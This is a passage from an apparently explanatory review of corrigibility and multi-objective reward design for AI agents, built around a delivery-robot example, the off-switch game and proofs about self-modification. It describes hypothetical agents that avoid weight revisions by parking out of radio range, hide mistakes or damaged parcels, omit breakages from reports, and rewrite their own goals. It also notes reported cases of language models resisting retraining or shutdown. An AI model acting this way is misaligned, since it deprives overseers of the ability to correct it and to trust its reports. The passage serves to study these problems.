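Gaebler and colleagues also took care that the label matched the behaviour. Agreement with a user may be sincere, so the grader compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. Grading errors remained, and even with a large penalty, a flattering answer can be rewarded if the grader scores its sycophancy too low. Behaviours missing from the list cannot be controlled directly.

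The training method also applied little optimization pressure. For each prompt, the researchers chose the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set and trained the models to imitate it. Reinforcement learning would give a model many more chances to find answers that exploit the graders, but the researchers leave that test for future work.

### Testing the policy as well

Separate objectives can therefore make an agent's incentives transparent. People can see which signals were rewarded in training and how heavily, and in some agents, which predictions determined an action. They still have to examine the agent's behaviour to learn what policy those incentives produced.

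*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) infers objectives from behaviour. In one case study, researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B with three popular reward models, all meant to capture general dialogue quality. The resulting policies differed strikingly, in ways that the reward scores alone did not reveal. One policy avoided explicit content but hedged where another model might refuse, and it was the only one that learned to validate users' feelings.

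The same behaviour can also have several explanations. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes training a model to accept that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop in code. If the model then writes loops that way, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, it may have inferred that the user wants the same thing, or the training may just have made that style more prominent. OpenAI therefore tests the model in cases where the grader's preference conflicts with that of the user or the company's leadership, and observes which one the model follows.

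Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to understand. They still expect separate objectives to make such a system more transparent than a single objective would. None of these experiments tests that expectation, since they used simulated games and robots, reward models and fairly small language models.

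## Whether explicit objectives make an agent easier to correct

Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate objectives also help an operator repair a fault after finding it. They propose a procedure called the review-and-adjust cycle, which they consider an essential feature of future AI.

### The review-and-adjust cycle

The system first learns a set of policies that covers the trade-offs people might want, then selects and carries out the one that best fits their current preferences. An overseer reviews the outcome after an incident or at a regular inspection and chooses a repair.

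| What the review finds | Repair | Example from the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| People dislike the trade-off | Select another stored policy | The operator raises the price of a breakage, and the robot moves from route A to route B |
| Predictions were wrong or very uncertain | Train further on the same objectives | Route B now breaks five items a trip, but the robot still predicts two |
| An objective was missing | Redesign the system | Residents complain about noise, which the robot does not measure |

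Only the first repair can be made without training. Separate objectives still help with the second, because the overseer can see which prediction failed, but they help very little with the third.

The overseer also has to choose the right repair. With a penalty of 1.25 per breakage, the robot expects a score of 4.5 from route B, but five breakages reduce the real score to 0.75. Raising the penalty above 1.5 would send the robot to route C and stop the damage. But the robot would still underestimate the breakages on route B, and it would return there if the penalty fell back below 1.5.

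Vamplew and colleagues want an agent to recognise trade-offs it has never faced. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, product damage and production. The system should ask a responsible person or, if it cannot reach one, shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for later review. Recognising an unfamiliar trade-off requires a measure of uncertainty about people's preferences, and keeping objectives separate does not by itself provide one.

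In their 2024 review, Vamplew and colleagues describe a small working version of the cycle, an agent built by Hadassah Harland and co-workers. It learns a set of policies and watches a person's reaction after each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of that person's preferences and selects a policy that fits the new model.

Separate objectives may also help developers before deployment. In experiments on limiting side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that on some problems, tuning a single-objective agent until it behaved safely was much harder and slower than tuning a multi-objective one.

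Besides stored policies, the cycle also requires that the setting people change governs what the agent does, that the right people control that setting, and that the agent does not interfere.

### Changing the trade-off while the agent runs

In a comment on the review by Smith and colleagues, Byrnes asked whether multi-objective learning is really a separate method. If an agent calculates a vector of values V and then applies a function S to turn it into one number, one could say it is doing ordinary single-objective learning with the objective S(V). For the delivery robot, S(V) might be the number of parcels minus half the number of breakages.

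Separate values let people inspect V. They also let people change S while the agent is running, which Byrnes thinks no single objective allows. He thinks hunger and nausea likewise change the value of eating.

Smith and colleagues replied that their agents combine the objectives when selecting an action, and that they would accept the description "single-objective" if the objectives were combined in the reward. Both sides therefore agree that it matters when the objectives are combined. Changing the combining function S can correct an agent immediately only if the agent still uses S to choose actions.

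In many systems with separate objectives, changing the weights does not change behaviour without further training. In actor-critic agents such as SAC-D and in language models trained with GRPO, a policy network that learned from the old weights chooses the actions. An agent that compares component values at each decision, or takes the weights as input, can respond to new weights at its next decision. But its value estimates may describe an outdated policy, and a new weight may have little influence on behaviour.

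The number of objectives is another limit. According to Vamplew and colleagues' 2024 review, most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use two to four. One well-known psychological theory lists ten basic human values. A system that treated each as an objective might need different algorithms.

### Who controls the weights

Vamplew and colleagues point out that the engineers who build a self-driving car are probably not ethicists or lawyers, and may not bear responsibility for its use. Other people should therefore decide its trade-offs, after getting a clear explanation of the options. Adjustable weights make this possible because the engineers no longer have to fix the trade-offs before training.

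But people who should not change the weights can do so just as easily. An operator who has fallen behind on deliveries could set the weight on breakages to zero. The robot would then switch from route B back to route A and break four more items on every trip. An intruder could make the same change without knowing anything about machine learning. If the robot had learned only from totals, the intruder would have to retrain it. The need for retraining makes legitimate revision harder, but it also gives some protection against sabotage.

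*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of someone who should not control an agent's off switch. An autonomous car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, since the child could not judge whether the car was driving badly. Harland's apologising agent raises a similar question, because the person whose displeasure it detects may not be the person its actions harm.

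When a system affects many people, even well-meaning operators need a way to combine different preferences. A single set of weights may represent the average person and neglect minorities. The affected people could instead vote on which policy to run, but Vamplew and colleagues warn in their 2024 review that this takes time and has the known problems of voting systems.

Some rules give more weight to whoever is worst off. Suppose one policy gives two people scores of 2 and 8, and another gives them 4 and 5. With a weight of 0.7 on the lower score and 0.3 on the higher one, the second policy scores 4.3 and the first 3.8, although the second has the smaller unweighted total. An overseer still has to choose the 0.7, and in the review-and-adjust cycle that overseer may be a human, another AI system, or the system under review.

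These difficulties are one argument for fixing the weights. Developers can test one fixed trade-off thoroughly, whereas every new setting may produce behaviour that nobody has tested. Ten objectives with five possible settings each give almost ten million combinations. OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release of a flattering version of GPT-4o, even though the company had only one new model to approve.

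Fixed weights also make behaviour more stable. Suppose the robot turns left at the first junction when the penalty for a breakage is 0.5, and the operator then raises the penalty to 2. The best remaining route is B, which scores 3, but the robot could have taken C, which scores 4, if the penalty had been 2 from the start. Frequent changes to the weights can therefore produce worse results than the best plan under the final weights.

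A third argument is accountability. The developer who chose the weights is responsible for the trade-off if they never change, but if an operator can change them, the two may blame each other. Logging every change would largely solve this problem, and might make it clearer who made each decision than the records of an old training run would.

The arguments for fixed weights are strongest when a system has many settings or a mistake could be serious. They are weaker for the delivery robot, where testing three policies covers every price. There, the developers could keep separate values, allow only tested settings, and require authorisation for each change. The operator would lose some speed and flexibility but would avoid retraining.

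### Why an agent might keep its old weights

So far, the agent has accepted whatever weights its operator chose. An agent that can predict and plan around changes to its weights may have a reason to avoid them. Suppose the delivery robot has a breakage weight of 0.5 and predicts that the operator will send a weight of 1.25 by radio tonight. If it receives the message, it will take route B from then on. If it parks out of range, it will keep taking route A.

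The robot compares these futures using its current weight. Route A is worth 7 points and route B is worth 6, so accepting the revision loses one point a trip. Over 100 trips, avoiding the message would be worth up to 100 points, the same as 100 undamaged parcels. B scores higher under the new weight, 4.5 to 2.5, but the robot does not use that weight in its decision.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that this reasoning would lead almost all sufficiently advanced systems to protect their goals from modification. It calls such tendencies drives because they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) lists three exceptions: a system might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal, delete part of a goal to save memory, or adopt a desire for retaliation to deter an opponent. None of these helps an operator who wants to change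 the penalty for a breakage.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) apply the argument to mistakes by programmers. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with corrections despite the usual incentives to resist them. An agent that maximises one goal may know that its programmers meant to give it another, but by default it still has a reason to stop them from changing its goal, and may have a reason to deceive them.

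Separate objectives do not remove the robot's incentive to avoid revision. A multi-objective robot would predict (7, −2) if it accepts the revision and (10, −6) if it avoids it. Under the old combining rule, accepting still scores 6 and avoiding still scores 7. The operator can change the rule easily only if the robot lets the change happen.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studied agents that can rewrite their own policies or goals, and showed that the result depends on how an agent evaluates its future. The table applies the paper's three types of agent to the revision from 0.5 to 1.25.

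| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping 0.5 | Value of accepting 1.25 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Uses its current weights and predicts its changed behaviour | 7 | 6 | It resists revision |
| Ignorant | Uses its current weights and assumes its behaviour will not change | 7 | 7 | It damages itself by accident |
| Hedonistic | Uses whatever weights will be in force | 7 | 4.5 | It changes its goal to one that is easier to satisfy |

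The hedonistic robot would prefer a penalty of zero for a breakage, because it could then score 10. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a command for rewriting its own goal. A hedonistic program would give itself the maximum score for every outcome and stop trying to win. A realistic program would keep its goal, because a future version that wasn't trying to win would win fewer games.

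Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only changes that leave its behaviour optimal by its original goal. This strengthened a result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which assumed that an agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. The property stops an agent from corrupting a correct goal, but it also gives an agent with a wrong goal a reason to resist its designers. Everitt and colleagues state that a realistic agent will resist changes by its designers, but their formal model covers only changes that an agent makes to itself.

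Training across many weights does not automatically solve the problem either. Suppose the delivery robot's weights sometimes change during training, and each reward uses the weights in force at the time. If the robot's actions can affect those weights, it may learn, like the hedonistic agent, to keep the penalty for breakages low, for example by hiding damaged parcels from the operator. Designers can avoid teaching it this particular behaviour by preventing its actions from affecting the weights during training.

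Smith and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that a multi-objective agent whose objectives conflict strongly might remove some of them to get a higher total. With a weight of 1.25 on breakage, a robot that deleted its breakage objective would take route A and raise its recorded score from 4.5 to 10. By its current weights, route A would score only 2.5. Whether the robot has a reason to delete the objective therefore depends on whether it evaluates the future by its current weights or the ones it would have after the deletion.

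An ordinary delivery robot that has learned values only for routes does not represent its own revision, so it behaves like the ignorant agent, and nothing above implies that it will evade its operator. Soares and colleagues say that the problem appears only when a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since reported experiments in which language models sometimes appeared to resist retraining or shutdown.

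### Penalties and compensation

Designers could add an objective that penalises resistance. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' review argued that incentives for self-modification become almost trivial to manage if the reward can include readings from physical sensors. For example, the delivery robot could lose two points for every trip it made with its radio link off. Avoiding the revision would then be worth 5 points and accepting it 6.

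Soares and colleagues doubt that such penalties would hold back a very capable agent. If the robot could block the message while the sensor showed a working link, it would still gain from avoiding the revision. A penalty for deception has the same weakness, since it gives the agent a reason to look for methods that the designers' definition does not cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. They would prefer an agent that never has the incentive to avoid revision.

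Another approach is to compensate the agent for what it loses when it is corrected. Soares and colleagues analysed this for a shutdown button and proved that the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown if the compensation is too low and a reason to cause it if the compensation is too high.

Suppose a robot expects 7 points if it continues working, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the operator will shut it down. The robot could cut that chance to 10 per cent by hiding its mistakes, or raise it to 90 per cent by behaving alarmingly. Either would lower its score for continuing to 6 points but leave the reward for shutdown unchanged. The robot then has an incentive to hide mistakes if the shutdown reward is below 4.75 points, and to behave alarmingly if it is above 7.25. If manipulation didn't lower the score, only a shutdown reward of exactly 7 would remove both incentives.

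A compensating reward of one point a trip makes the robot indifferent between keeping the old breakage weight and accepting the new one. But an indifferent robot also has no reason to maintain the radio link the operator needs for later revisions, or to make sure it receives the right instruction.

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a safety layer that counteracts an agent's incentive to resist when authorised people change its goals. The layer also gives the agent an incentive to protect key parts of the layer itself. Holtman supports the design with proofs and simulations, but the proofs assume a non-hostile environment, and a strong enough attacker could still break the layer. The layer adds cooperation through a separate mechanism, which a designer could use with either a scalar or a vector reward.

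### Treating stated weights as evidence

An agent may be easier to correct if it does not treat its weights as certain. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. The designer probably chose numbers that produced good behaviour in the training environment, but may not have considered other situations. Their model is

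P(stated weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. The robot infers from the stated weights which true weights are likely.

In the original delivery environment, route A is the best choice whenever the penalty per broken item is below 0.75. A designer's stated penalty of 0.5 therefore gives the robot little reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.2 or 0.7. Suppose a new route then opens that delivers 14 parcels and breaks 13 items. A robot that takes the 0.5 literally would switch to the new route, which scores 7.5 at that penalty. But the new route beats A only if the true penalty is below about 0.57, so a cautious robot would stay on A or ask the operator.

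Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated landscape of dirt and grass. The designer rewarded reaching a target and preferred dirt to grass, but forgot that lava might exist. Lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. The robot that took the reward literally often drove through lava, because the reward gave lava an arbitrary value. The robot that was uncertain about the reward considered many possible rewards and planned for the worst of them, so it avoided lava much more often. Both robots did worse when they had to rely on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

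A drawback of planning for the worst case is that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. It would go around a giant pot of gold, for example. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The method also depends on the true reward being one of the possibilities the robot considers, or at least close to one.

Soares and colleagues raise a deeper version of this objection. Suppose programmers build an agent that is uncertain about what satisfies people, and tell it to maximise their internal satisfaction. The agent might willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them, because it has no uncertainty about whether the programmers gave it the right objective.

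### When uncertainty makes an agent defer

In the off-switch game, uncertainty can give an agent a reason to accept correction. A robot tries to maximise value for a person but does not know exactly what that person values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off.

The next table uses a hypothetical route worth 3 if it is good and −2 if it is bad. Switching off is worth 0.

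| Chance that the route is good | Act at once | Ask someone who is always right | Ask someone who is wrong one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.26 |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.82 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.85 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide. If the robot is certain what the person wants, however, waiting is best only if the person is perfectly rational. A robot that is 80 per cent sure its route is good should ask even a fallible person, because that person will usually stop a bad route. If it is 99 per cent sure, it should act without asking, because the person's mistakes would do more harm than their advice would prevent.

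*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person communicates a preference and the robot uses machine learning to estimate what they value. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain about those values, though uncertainty is not always enough.

Long-term correction is difficult because the robot learns from every approval or refusal. As it becomes more confident, it can have less reason to ask. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but if the true objective is missing from the possibilities it considers, it may become confident in a wrong answer and stop accepting correction.

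A robot that has become certain the penalty for a breakage is 0.5 may treat an instruction to use 1.25 as a mistake, even when the operator's priorities have really changed. Designers could reduce this risk by modelling preferences as changing over time, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. They would still have to decide how quickly preferences can change and whose instructions count as evidence.

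An agent can keep its objectives separate and also treat their weights as uncertain. Inverse reward design already uses a weighted sum of features, and the parrot example relies on an agent that can detect when it is unsure about a trade-off. In both cases, uncertainty gives the agent its reason to defer, so a vector agent that is certain of its weights has no more reason to defer than a scalar one.

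### Giving obedience the highest priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses separate objectives in a different way. The agent has five, in order of priority:

1. Waiting for human approval.
2. Keeping the off switch usable.
3. Making only true statements.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
5. Doing its task.

Nayebi calls the ordering lexicographic. A strict lexicographic rule compares options on the first objective and uses the next only to break ties. Nayebi's proposal approximates this rule with a weighted sum. It limits each score and sets the weights far enough apart that lower priorities cannot outweigh higher ones.

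Suppose task scores run from −1 to 1, any irreversible step loses at least half a point on the fourth objective, and the five weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. These figures satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 20 points. It gains nothing on the second objective, because waiting already keeps the switch usable. The most the agent could gain on truthfulness, reversibility and its task is 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points, so it should wait.

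Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent has a reason to wait even when it is certain that its action is good and the person is fallible, because the reward for waiting does not depend on what the agent learns. It still maximises one number with weights fixed in advance, so it also fits Byrnes's description of S(V). It obeys because its designers reward approval and give that reward a large weight. Measuring each part separately helps designers build and check it, but would not by itself make the agent obey.

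The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements. Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure in a single step is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × reward error)

The three Δ terms are safety margins that depend on the gaps between the weights. In the example they are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first bracket equals 3.2. If every objective's score could be wrong by 0.01, the weighted reward could be wrong by 0.29. Even with perfect planning, the formula would then give a limit of about 3.7, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Small measurement errors can therefore make the proof's guarantee useless, although this does not mean that the agent would usually fail. Scaling up all the weights does not help because the error grows with them.

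Nayebi presents proofs rather than experiments with a trained agent, but suggests ways to measure each objective in current language models. The measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens. Extending them to agents that use tools for hours would require better data. Robots and programming agents also have far more possible actions than the simplest version of the formal model includes.

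Even with perfect measurements, the agent could still influence the overseer. The truthfulness objective checks whether each statement is true, so an agent could report ten parcels delivered and omit six breakages. It would have a reason to do this if approval raised its task score. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still be harmful on balance. The proof that people benefit assumes that the overseer refuses whenever the expected result is worse than shutdown. A careless overseer could approve harmful actions, and careful oversight would require deciding whether to approve the agent's actions at every step.

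The proposal is better suited to changing the agent's task than to changing its highest priorities. Nayebi would build the five objectives into the agent and copy them into every agent it creates. An intruder might still overwrite them, and Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every altered agent, whether it will ever behave unsafely. An agent could stay harmless unless some unrelated calculation finishes, and no program can predict in every case whether a calculation will finish. An operator could feasibly test a revised agent over a limited number of steps, but the test would not rule out a later failure.
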